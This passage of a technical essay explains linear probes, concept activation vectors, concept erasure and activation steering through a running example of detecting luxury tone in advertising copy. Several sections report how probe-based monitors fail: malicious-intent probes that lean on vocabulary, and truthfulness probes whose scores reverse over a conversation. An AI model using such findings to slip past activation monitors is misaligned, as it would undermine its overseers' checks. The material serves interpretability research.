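The layer-0 check doesn't work with the last token in the luxury example, because every passage ends in the same full stop. Leung averaged over all the tokens in a prompt, and the luxury team should do the same at both layer 0 and layer 20. If averaged embeddings gave 104 correct labels and averaged activations at layer 20 gave 110, a probe could achieve most of the apparent success at layer 20 from the individual words alone.

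A low score at layer 0 rules out shortcuts that add up word scores, but not those that need two or three words in combination, which the first few blocks could easily detect. Wang and colleagues' probes already scored 94% to 98% on their original datasets at the first layer.

### Accurate probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes to detect objects using only photographs that did not contain those objects. They used ResNet-50, the image classifier that Alain and Bengio had studied, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 photographs without horses that this probe had wrongly classified as containing horses, and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other photographs without horses.

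On average, the ordinary probes labelled 81% of test photographs correctly and the second probes 74%. The directions of the two probes for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same room. So much of an ordinary probe's accuracy could come from things that tend to accompany the object, such as pasture in the case of horses. But some of the mistaken photographs may have shown similar animals, and a probe trained on those would learn some features of horses themselves.

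The luxury team could repeat this procedure with a large set of plain product descriptions. It would collect the ones that the probe mistakes for luxury copy and train a second probe to separate them from the rest. If the second probe did almost as well as the first on the original test, the team should read the misclassified descriptions to see what they have in common.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also propose three measures of whether a probe has captured the intended concept. The first, hard accuracy, is accuracy on photographs whose backgrounds have been swapped for random ones. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55% on these photographs. The best of the ten training methods they compared reached only 61%, so the altered photographs may simply have been difficult for the network.

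The second measure is the share of the evidence for an object that comes from the part of the picture containing it. For ordinary probes this was only 16%. As a rough equivalent for text, the team can list which tokens contribute most to the score of a probe on averaged activations, because that score is the average of the probe's scores for the separate tokens. The list is only a guide, because each token's activation also reflects the tokens before it.

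The third measure, augmentation robustness, is the most directly useful for luxury copy. Change something that shouldn't matter, such as the price, and let Δz be the resulting change in the activation. With a direction v of length 1,

R = 1 − average of |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖

R is 1 if the change has no effect on the probe's score and 0 if the activation moves only along v. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.99, so even with an R of 0.94 for changes in price, a luxury direction would be considerably more sensitive to price than a random one. The ordinary image probes scored 0.938 for random backgrounds.

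These experiments also show a disadvantage of the difference of means. Suppose 99 of 100 luxury passages contain "exquisite". The one exception barely changes the average, so the difference-of-means direction still points strongly towards that word. But a trained classifier can adjust its boundary to fit the exception. Consistent with this, the trained image probes became more accurate with more examples, while the difference of means did not.

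### Passages in which the words mislead

One way to test whether a probe depends on vocabulary is to remove the most predictive words. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that this reduced the AUC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes then ranked at least 90% of pairs of malicious and harmless prompts the wrong way round, whereas losing information alone would bring the AUC to about 0.5. Removing words may have made the malicious prompts look unusually harmless, so the test probably exaggerates the probes' dependence on vocabulary.

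A cleaner method, which the same paper also uses, is to compare texts that share vocabulary but belong to different classes. For luxury tone, the team could vary the tone and the stock vocabulary separately. The earlier sentence "fifty metres of water trouble it not at all" is luxurious without any stock words. Plain copy can contain stock words as product names: "The Exquisite kettle holds 1.7 litres. The Timeless holds 1.5." With 30 passages of each kind, constructed results might look like this:

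| Test passages | Probe correct | Word-count baseline correct |
|---|---|---|
| Luxury tone, stock words | 28 | 29 |
| Luxury tone, no stock words | 24 | 11 |
| Plain tone, stock words | 21 | 8 |
| Plain tone, no stock words | 29 | 28 |

The two classifiers are equally accurate where the words agree with the tone. In the middle two rows, where the words are misleading, the probe gets 45 of 60 right and the baseline gets 19. That would be good evidence that the probe responds to more than stock vocabulary, although the probe's nine mistakes on plain passages with stock words suggest that the vocabulary still affects it.

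Ironic text is a harder test, and its labels are less clear. "This exquisite bucket has attended the discerning mop since 2009" has the vocabulary and rhythm of luxury copy, but most readers would find it comic. The right label depends on whether the team cares about the style being imitated or the impression on the reader, and the team should decide this before looking at any scores.

### The same direction in a different conversation

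These tests all use separate passages, but a company may want to apply the probe within long prompts or conversations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that what a direction appears to represent can reverse during a conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. An instruction to answer everything with its opposite, followed by two examples, was enough to make false answers score as more factual than true ones. This could mean that the probe had detected which answer was expected, so they added opposite-answer prompts to the training data to find a direction that still separated true from false answers under those prompts.

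Even the improved direction failed in some conversations. In one, a chatbot discussed its own consciousness, and in another it made mystical claims about chakras. By the end, the scores for true and false answers to questions on these subjects had reversed, while scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to 0%. Stories presented as fiction had a much weaker effect, and a model with 4 billion parameters showed little change.

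Lampinen and colleagues think a model's representations may adapt to the role it is playing. A luxury direction might similarly reflect the tone that suits the whole document. If so, a plain description could score as luxury when it follows a request for luxury copy. The team can test this by scoring the same passages after a luxury brief, after a plain brief and on their own. The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues covered only a few conversations and didn't examine tone, so nobody knows how large the effect would be.

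### What the probe must predict beyond the words

Tone partly consists of word choice, so a probe that ignored vocabulary altogether would be a poor detector of luxury tone. Replacing "exquisite" with "good" makes a passage sound less luxurious, which means the word is part of the tone. A price only accompanies the tone, since changing £4,000 to £40 and nothing else leaves the tone much the same.

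*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained language models on individual authors' works, sometimes keeping only the content words or only the function words (such as "the" and "of"). Both kinds of word contributed to an author's recognisable style. But models trained on content words alone distinguished authors less well than models trained on the full text, so a list of distinctive vocabulary doesn't capture all of an author's style.

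The objection is right that sensitivity to "exquisite" isn't an error, but the layer could still encode nothing more general than a set of words. The claim "layer 20 encodes luxury tone" means more than "the text contains these words" only if the probe predicts differences in tone that the words alone don't predict. When two passages have similar vocabulary but readers find one more luxurious, the probe should usually score that one higher. It should also give similar scores to passages that use different words but that readers find equally luxurious.

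One can test this on new passages rated by readers. Let t be a passage's score from the text-only baseline, s its score from the probe, and p the probability that readers call it luxurious. Then fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂s

on half of the passages and predict the ratings of the other half, with and without s. If including s makes the predictions better, the activations contain information about tone that the baseline misses.

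How much a probe adds depends on the baseline. It may add a lot to single-word counts, less to phrase counts, and nothing to a second language model that judges tone well. Adding nothing to the second model wouldn't count against layer 20, because a reader also learns the tone entirely from the text. The team should say which baseline the probe beat and on what kind of passages.

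## Does the probe's direction belong to the layer or to the training sample?

If the luxury probe predicts readers' ratings better than every text-only baseline, that is good evidence that layer 20 encodes something about tone, but much weaker evidence that the direction of the probe's weights reflects the layer rather than the training sample. People use such directions to judge which concepts a model represents similarly, to measure how far fine-tuning rotated a concept, and to choose a vector to add to the activations to make the output more luxurious. High accuracy doesn't justify any of these uses, because two equally accurate probes can point in quite different directions.

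Even with unlimited training data, the direction that classifies passages most accurately might differ from the concept's direction. With 360 passages, the probe's direction also depends on which passages the copywriter happened to write.

### Why the best classifier can point away from the concept

In a constructed example, each activation consists of two numbers. The first averages 1 higher for luxury passages than for plain ones, and the second has the same average in both groups, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, as might happen if sentence length raised or lowered both together.

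If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate linear classifier has weights

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), so w is proportional to (1, −0.8). This vector is 39 degrees from the concept direction and gives a large weight to a number that carries no information about tone by itself.

The weight of −0.8 is still useful because the second number shows roughly how much of the first is due to sentence length, and the classifier subtracts that part. With weights (1, 0), the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1, and a boundary halfway between the means labels 69% of passages correctly. With weights (1, −0.8), the group means are still 1 apart, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The standard deviation falls to 0.6, and accuracy rises to 80%.

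Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned brain researchers about this problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), although the second sensor picks up no brain signal. A surgeon who chose where to cut from these weights could remove the wrong tissue. Haufe and colleagues call a classifier's weights a "filter" and use "pattern" for the direction in which the data move when the signal changes.

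To turn a filter into a pattern, one multiplies it by the covariance matrix of the data:

pattern ∝ Σw

In the example, the first entry of Σw is 1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 0.36 and the second is 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = 0, which recovers the concept direction. This works because each entry is the covariance between one coordinate and the classifier's score. The second coordinate has a weight of −0.8, but it doesn't rise or fall with the score. Using the covariance of all passages instead of the covariance within groups changes 0.36 to 0.61 but leaves the direction the same.

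For two groups and the optimal weights above, the pattern is always the difference of means, so the luxury team can compute that directly and skip the multiplication. But the difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, as in the earlier example of "exquisite", so the pattern isn't necessarily a purer measure of the concept.

With that caveat, some evidence favours patterns. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares a series of directions running from the filter to the pattern on Waterbirds, a collection of photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Results improved steadily as the directions got closer to the pattern.

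### Representation vectors and probe vectors

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes the same distinction in the theory of linear representations. It gives each feature two vectors. The feature adds its representation vector a to the activation, and a linear probe uses the probe vector b to read the feature's strength. For the probe to read one feature without interference from the others, b must have a dot product of about 1 with that feature's a and about 0 with every other feature's a.

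Suppose luxury has the representation vector (1, 0) and formality has (0.8, 0.6). A passage with a luxury of 2 and a formality of 1 then has the activation

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.8, 0.6)

Taking the dot product with luxury's own representation vector gives 2.8, which is too high because formality contributes 0.8. The right probe vector, (1, −4/3), is perpendicular to formality's vector and gives 2.8 − 0.8 = 2. It points 53 degrees away from luxury's vector.

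This matters for steering the model. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises luxury by 1 and leaves formality unchanged. Adding the probe vector raises luxury by 2.78 and lowers formality by 2.22, since (1, −4/3) = 2.78 × (1, 0) − 2.22 × (0.8, 0.6).

A feature's representation vector and probe vector can be almost perpendicular. In one construction by Garg and colleagues, all representation vectors share a large common component, and all probe vectors share another one, perpendicular to the first. If each common component is three times as long as the part specific to a feature, the feature's two vectors have a cosine of about 0.1, which is an angle of about 84 degrees. The probe vectors of any two features have a cosine of about 0.9, even if the features are unrelated. So a high cosine between two probes doesn't prove that the model treats their concepts as similar.

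The theorem shows that such an arrangement is possible, but not that language models use it. Garg and colleagues also prove that it cannot occur if the vectors are short. Since a·b is about 1, the cosine of the angle between a and b is about 1 divided by the product of their lengths. If neither vector is longer than 1, they must point in nearly the same direction.

### Tests of pattern-based CAVs

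*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) applies patterns to concept activation vectors (CAVs). For yes-or-no labels, the pattern-based CAV equals the difference between the two class means. The paper compares it with the weights of four kinds of linear classifier on image networks.

To get a known concept direction, researchers added a timestamp to photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands, or swapped one body part on computer-drawn birds. The true direction for each picture was its activation with the concept minus its activation without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network and for all three kinds of picture, the pattern-based CAV was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine were. The support vector machine, however, separated the classes better.

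The first half of that result is partly built into the test, because the difference of means estimates the average of such differences. In the paired luxury data, the average of the 180 differences within training pairs exactly equals the luxury mean minus the plain mean.

A more independent test used CAVs to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma training images, so that the network learned to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They then trained it further with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp's CAV. On test images that all had timestamps, VGG16's accuracy was 28% before the repair. It rose to 37% with the best classifier weights and to 69% with the pattern-based CAV, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82% to 80%. The pattern-based CAV's advantage was much smaller in a vision transformer, at 73% compared with 72%. Transformers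 are closer to the luxury example, so a team working with a language model shouldn't expect gains as large as VGG16's.

A filter can also give the wrong TCAV score. In the two-number example, suppose the output depends only on the second number and rises with it. Luxury moves only the first number, so the output's true sensitivity to luxury is zero. But the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.78, −0.62), which gives a negative sensitivity for every passage and a TCAV score of 0. The team would wrongly conclude that luxury consistently lowers the output.

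Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present in an example. The disagreement is therefore mostly about purpose, because a filter is better for detecting luxury tone, while a pattern is usually better for describing how that tone changes the activations.

### Directions between the two

A penalty gives directions that lie between the filter and the pattern. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies such a family, which one can write as

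w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where I is the identity matrix. For the two-number example, this gives:

| λ | Direction | Angle from the concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 80% |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 22° | 76% |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 70% |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% |

A trained logistic probe doesn't follow this formula exactly, but a strong penalty moves its direction towards the difference of means too.

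The angle between the two directions in a real language model seems to depend on how cleanly the classes separate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosines between logistic weights and the difference of means, averaged over layers. For compassion, the cosines were 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model, or angles of roughly 8 and 11 degrees. For honesty, they were 0.94 and 0.80, or about 20 and 37 degrees. The lowest cosine came from the Qwen model, where honest and dishonest activations overlapped more. The 39 degrees in the constructed example is therefore large but plausible.

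### How much the direction depends on the sample

Another set of training passages would give another direction. *Concept activation vectors* treats a CAV as a random vector and derives its average and its spread. The difference of means has the average μ₊ − μ₋ and the covariance

Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of examples with and without the concept.

In an earlier hypothetical example, the luxury and plain means at layer 20 were 4 units apart, and the total variance was 400, of which 396 was within the groups. With 180 passages of each kind, the estimated difference of means has a sampling variance of 396/180 + 396/180 = 4.4, summed over all coordinates. The squared length of the true difference is 16. If the sampling error is spread over many dimensions, most of it is perpendicular to the true direction, and the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about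 √(16/20.4) = 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees.

The directions from two separate samples of this size both contain error, and the cosine between them is about 16/20.4 = 0.78, or an angle of 38 degrees. So sampling alone could turn the luxury direction about as much as correlated noise did in the two-number example. With four times as many passages, the angle between the two directions would still be about 21 degrees. The real error should be somewhat smaller, because the pairing cancels many differences between products.

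The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is nearly always between −0.05 and 0.05. A cosine of 0.78 between probes trained on two samples is therefore overwhelming evidence that their directions have something in common. But it corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees, so it is a poor basis for claiming that a direction moved by 20 degrees.

#### The choice of negative examples

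Since the average direction is μ₊ − μ₋, changing the negative examples changes what the CAV means. Suppose one coordinate measures tone and another formality, and the averages are (2, 1) for luxury copy, (0, 0) for plain copy and (0, 3) for contracts. Luxury minus plain gives (2, 1), so formality raises a passage's luxury score, while luxury minus contracts gives (2, −2), so formality lowers it. The two directions are 72 degrees apart, and collecting more passages of each kind would not bring them closer. *Concept activation vectors* calls the usual choice of negatives "rather arbitrary" and argues that researchers have largely overlooked its effect.

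The number of negatives matters too. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of a penalised logistic CAV with a fixed set of concept examples eventually falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random negatives grows. Their experiments on images, tables of personal data and film reviews broadly agreed, but one curve they fitted for an image network, 7.71/N + 0.10, levels off at 0.10.

Wenkmann and Garreau held the concept examples fixed, so the 1/N rule leaves out the error from those examples. In the luxury calculation, unlimited plain passages would remove only half of the sampling variance, because the variance from the 180 luxury passages would remain. For a stable direction, they recommend a larger sample in each run rather than more runs, which is the opposite of their advice for stable TCAV scores.

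### How the penalty affects accuracy and stability

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how tuning the penalty on a logistic probe affects the probe's direction. It used six language models and six sets of human-written text on subjects such as sentiment and sarcasm. For every layer, the researchers chose the penalty that gave the highest accuracy on validation examples. They compared the tuned probe with one that had a fixed penalty equivalent to the common setting C = 1.0, and with the difference of means.

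To test stability, they refitted each probe 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the training examples each time, and averaged the absolute cosines between the resulting directions. Across 18 combinations of model and data set, the median of this average was 0.90 for probes with a tuned penalty and 0.81 for probes with the penalty fixed at C = 1.0. The tuned probes were also more accurate, by an average of 3.5 percentage points across all layers. The fixed penalty was therefore probably too weak, and a team that keeps C = 1.0 out of habit may lose both accuracy and stability.

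The difference of means was more stable on average than the tuned probe, but its accuracy was 7.2 points lower. At the best layer for each task, the accuracy gap was 4.0 points. This trade-off is expected from the two-number example, because the difference of means ignores correlations between coordinates. It therefore has less to estimate from a small sample but can't cancel shared noise.

Gao and colleagues explain the role of the penalty by splitting a probe's direction into a part of length α along the true direction and a perpendicular part of length σ. Two probes trained on independent samples then have a cosine of about

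α² / (α² + σ²)

which has the same form as 16/20.4 above. The penalty changes both parts, and in their simplified model a stronger penalty isn't always better.

Stability doesn't prove that a direction is right, because a vector fixed in advance would get a perfect stability score. The refits in this test also share most of their data, so directions look more stable than they would with new text. For the luxury difference of means, refits that each drop a random 20% of the passages would differ by only about 18 degrees, compared with 38 degrees for directions fitted to separate samples.

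### Concepts that change with the layer or come together

Some of the variation in CAVs comes from the network rather than the sample. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) asked whether CAVs for the same concept at two layers have the same effect. They call two CAVs consistent if adding the first to the earlier layer's activations always changes the later layer's activations by exactly the second.

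A nonlinear step usually makes this impossible. For example, if a step replaces negative numbers with zero, adding 1 to an input of 1 raises its output from 1 to 2, but adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves its output at 0. The change depends on the input, so no single vector at the later layer can match it. In ResNet-50, CAVs for stripes at neighbouring layers were more consistent than random ones, but even vectors optimised for consistency didn't match exactly.

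TCAV scores from different layers can lead to contradictory conclusions. In one network trained on computer-drawn shapes, a cross appeared to make a certain class more likely at one layer and less likely at the next. The shape probes were over 93% accurate at every layer, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the contradiction. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs for several layers. Likewise, results from a luxury direction at layer 20 shouldn't be generalized to the whole model.

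They also studied entangled concepts, where the CAV for one concept also responds to another. They trained networks on three versions of the drawings. When colour and shape were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive cosine similarity. When only triangles could be red, it was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were nearly the same. CAVs for different colours often had negative cosine similarity, so the direction for "red" partly meant "not blue".

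In the second version, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the class was not defined by colour. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score misleading because the network recognised every striped triangle in the test set. This supports their view but doesn't prove it, since a network can classify every example correctly and still be slightly more confident when a triangle is red.

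A company's advertising is likely to have the same problem. If luxury copy nearly always accompanies high prices, the model may learn one direction for both, or it may learn two directions that a probe trained on unbalanced examples combines. Training the CAV on matched pairs with identical prices can rule out the second possibility. If the CAV still responds strongly to price, the model itself probably links price with luxury tone.

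### How to report a direction

To measure the sampling error, the luxury team can draw 180 pairs with replacement from the 180 training pairs, so that some pairs repeat and others are left out, and train a new probe on them. They repeat this a few hundred times and record the angle between each new direction and the original one. For the difference of means in the example above, the typical angle would be about 25 degrees, close to the 28 degrees between the original estimate and the true direction.

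The team should keep each pair together when resampling and choose the penalty again in every refit. Choosing it by leaving out product categories keeps all copies of a pair on the same side of the split. Resampling whole categories instead of pairs would show how much the direction depends on the kinds of product in the data, although nine categories are too few for a precise answer.

The team should then compute the angle between the logistic weights and the difference of means, with both in the model's original coordinates. In a made-up example, the two are 35 degrees apart, and each typically moves by 8 degrees when refitted. That gap is too large to be sampling error, and the probe is probably using some coordinates to cancel noise. If each moved by 30 degrees, the same gap could be sampling error. The team should report this spread with any angle, including one between a base model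 and its fine-tuned version.

Sampling error also makes similar concepts look less similar. Even if two concepts had exactly the same direction in the model, independent estimates as noisy as the ones above would have a cosine of only 0.78. Using the same negative passages for both concepts makes them look more similar. If the team computed luxury minus ordinary and plain minus ordinary, as an earlier section suggested, and the three kinds of passage didn't differ, both directions would be pure noise. Their cosine would still be about 0.5 with groups of equal size, because both subtract the same ordinary average. Using different ordinary passages for each direction avoids this.

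## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can beat every text-only baseline and have a stable direction even if the model never uses what the probe reads. To test use more directly than TCAV's gradients do, one can remove the tone from the activations, or add more of it, and see how the output changes.

### Properties that the task did not need

Bau Lab's *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability* gives a hypothetical example in which a probe reads the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy, although the model probably doesn't use that number.

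In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes can detect a property that a network did not need for its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used two training sets of the same size, an ordinary one and one in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Small neural-network probes then predicted the tense of new sentences. For one type of network, the probes were 82.8% accurate after training on the past-tense set and 82.9% after training on the ordinary set, compared with 50% for guessing.

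Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. With random starting embeddings, the two figures were 63.1% and 63.8%. So the networks had mostly kept information they started with. A base model's encoding of luxury tone could survive fine-tuning in the same way.

In a simpler test, networks compared strings of letters, and only the first letter of each string mattered. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

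### Projecting the tone out

The simplest kind of removal deletes one direction. If v is the luxury direction, scaled to length 1, then x·v is the activation's position along it, and the edited activation is

x′ = x − (x·v)v

With v = (0.8, 0.6) and x = (3, 1), x·v is 3 and x′ is (0.6, −0.8). The dot product of x′ with v is 0, as it would be for any other x, so the original probe now gives every passage the same score.

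A new probe may still succeed after we project out the first probe's direction. In the two-number example from the previous section, luxury raised only the first number, but the best classifier had weights (1, −0.8) and was 80% accurate. If we project out that direction, a new classifier can still label 59% of passages correctly. Iterative nullspace projection, introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), therefore trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats both steps on what remains until a new probe does no better than guessing.

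Each round also deletes any other information along that direction. In the example, projecting out the difference of means, (1, 0), would have been enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one such projection removed gender from word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and changed the rest of the embedding space less.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds a gentler edit with a single formula. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes it as the affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that changes the activations least, in average squared distance, while leaving nothing for a linear classifier to use. For a yes-or-no concept and an invertible covariance matrix, it simplifies to

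x′ = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

where μ is the average activation, δ is the difference of means and w = Σ⁻¹δ is the best classifier's direction. So LEACE uses the filter to estimate how much luxury an activation contains, and then subtracts that much of the pattern. In the two-number example, it replaces the first number with 0.8 times the second. The average squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for projecting out (1, 0).

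The 360 training passages are too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions well. But the team knows every passage's label, and for that case *LEACE* (2023) gives a version of its erasure method that doesn't need the matrix. When the two groups are the same size, it subtracts δ/2 from each luxury activation and adds δ/2 to each plain one, which makes the two averages equal.

All these methods remove only what a linear classifier can use, so later blocks, which are nonlinear, may still detect the tone. For example, the two groups' activations could have the same average but different spreads. Removing the tone only at the last token is also incomplete, because later blocks can copy it from earlier tokens. The team should edit every token and use new probes to check whether the tone reappears in later layers.

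### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a model uses a concept by removing that concept from its activations. They applied iterative nullspace projection to the final activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right 94% of the time because the word was visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

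| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could read where phrases start, but removing that information did not lower the model's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 points, far more than the random control did. Supplying the correct parts of speech again and retraining the final step brought accuracy back to 97%, so losing that information probably caused the drop.

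The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at random was nearly as harmful as removing the 738 that probes used to predict those relations. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance, but they tested only six properties, which is too few to show that there is none.

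Whether a model uses a concept can also depend on what it has to output. Removing information about where phrases start lowered BERT's performance by 0.8 points when the researchers hid the word it had to predict, but had no effect when the word was visible.

### Removal that damages other features

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that removing a concept can lower a model's performance even if the model never used that concept, because probes also give weight to features that correlate with it.

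Suppose an activation consists of a number for tone and a number for price, and the output depends only on price. In ordinary company copy the two are usually correlated, so the team's probe has the direction (0.8, 0.6). For a passage with the activation (2, 1), projecting out this direction leaves (0.24, −0.32). The price number has changed from positive to negative, so the output changes, and the team wrongly concludes that the model uses tone. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can mix features in this way even if the tone number alone would separate the training data perfectly.

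They then trained classifiers on data in which a concept never varied, so that the classifiers would not use it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradicted each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data for the probes, repeated projection eventually reduced this classifier to guessing. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation. Stopping the removal early did not reliably solve the problem, because a classifier in a synthetic test became *more* sensitive to the concept partway through.

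The classifier's accuracy stayed above chance when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated, which is another reason to use the matched pairs for luxury tone. The team can also check an output that tone should not affect, such as the answer to "How wide is the case?" If removing the tone changes that answer, the projection has removed more than tone.

### Steering towards luxury

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model writes:

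x′ = x + αv

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, choose α separately for each input, so that the probe's probability just reaches a target. The formula is

α = (target score − current score) / ‖w‖

The toy passage from the first section had a score of 0.8, and the probe's weights had length 1. A probability of 0.95 requires a score of 2.94, so α is 2.94 − 0.8 = 2.14. Using this α raises the probe's score but may not change the text, so someone still has to judge the text.

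Zhang and colleagues steered Llama-2-7b-chat towards several concepts. In continuing negative film reviews in a positive tone, their best method had a success score of 0.56, compared with 0.53 for a prompt. Formality is the closest of their concepts to luxury tone, and the few sample outputs they present for it show why fluency needs its own rating. With the formal direction, the model wrote, "Please, please, please, give me the honor to assist you", and with the informal one it added giggles and winks throughout a description of a building.

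For luxury tone, the team could request a plain description of each of the 60 test products and add the luxury direction at layer 20 for every token the model writes. Readers who don't know which texts the team steered would rate tone and fluency, and an editor would compare the facts with the product sheet. The same test with random directions of equal length shows what any change of that size does, and a direction for another tone shows whether the effect is specific to luxury. Constructed results might look like this:

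| Direction added | Rated luxurious (of 60) | Rated fluent | All facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 59 | 58 |
| Luxury | 39 | 54 | 53 |
| Random (average of 20) | 7 | 55 | 55 |
| Formal | 17 | 56 | 55 |

Random directions hardly affect the tone, so the 33 extra luxury ratings depend on which direction is used. Random directions reduce fluency and factual accuracy almost as much as the luxury direction does, so those losses probably come from the size of the change. The formal direction adds 11 luxury ratings, which suggests that readers partly respond to formality.

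The same controls apply to removing the direction. The team would ask the model for luxury copy, remove the direction, and check whether the copy becomes plainer while keeping the same facts and staying fluent.

### Good detectors that steer badly

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. To evaluate steering, a language model rated each output 0, 1 or 2 on concept presence, instruction following and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0.

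| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without concept labels, to split activations into many separate features. Its features were much worse than the probe at detection but better at steering. When the features were chosen for how well they detected each concept, their AUC rose to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both detection and steering and did well at both, so a single direction can serve both purposes if it is trained for both.

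The difference of means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high for steering. This fits the distinction between patterns and filters. Both steering scores were low, though, and prompting did far better. A classifier based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.914, so many of these concepts were probably easier to detect from vocabulary than luxury tone would be.

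Shafran and Geva offer a more specific explanation for the weak probes. In four language models, the output was sensitive to only a few dozen directions in any one context, with medians between 23 and 47. When they restricted probes to the 128 directions that affected the output most, steering scores rose by between 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. An ordinary probe therefore seems to gain a little accuracy from directions that barely affect the output. The restricted probes often steered about as well as the difference of means, which is simpler to compute. In an advertising copy experiment described in a later section, some feature clusters also had no effect on the output.

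### A direction that predicts and steers

The clearest success comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a story, and recorded which one it chose. From these choices, they scored each task by how readily the model chose it. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87.

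Gilg and colleagues then steered the model at layer 23 by adding the probe's direction to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracting it from those on the other's. As the strength went from −6% to +6% of the average activation's length, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. Random directions of the same size had no effect. They chose this range after seeing the results, but that choice is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

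Projecting the same direction out of every token, however, left 98% to 99% of the choices unchanged, even at layer 23. Someone who ran only this test would have concluded that the model didn't use the direction.

The most likely explanation, which Gilg and colleagues suggest, is that the model can still choose by using other directions. After they projected out the first direction, new probes predicted the scores almost as well for tasks on familiar topics, but much worse for tasks on unfamiliar ones. Strangely, projecting out a random direction changed more choices, between 4% and 25%. They think random directions may disrupt something the model does use. A plain projection also deletes the part of the activation that all inputs share, which may also matter. LEACE avoids this by subtracting μ first.

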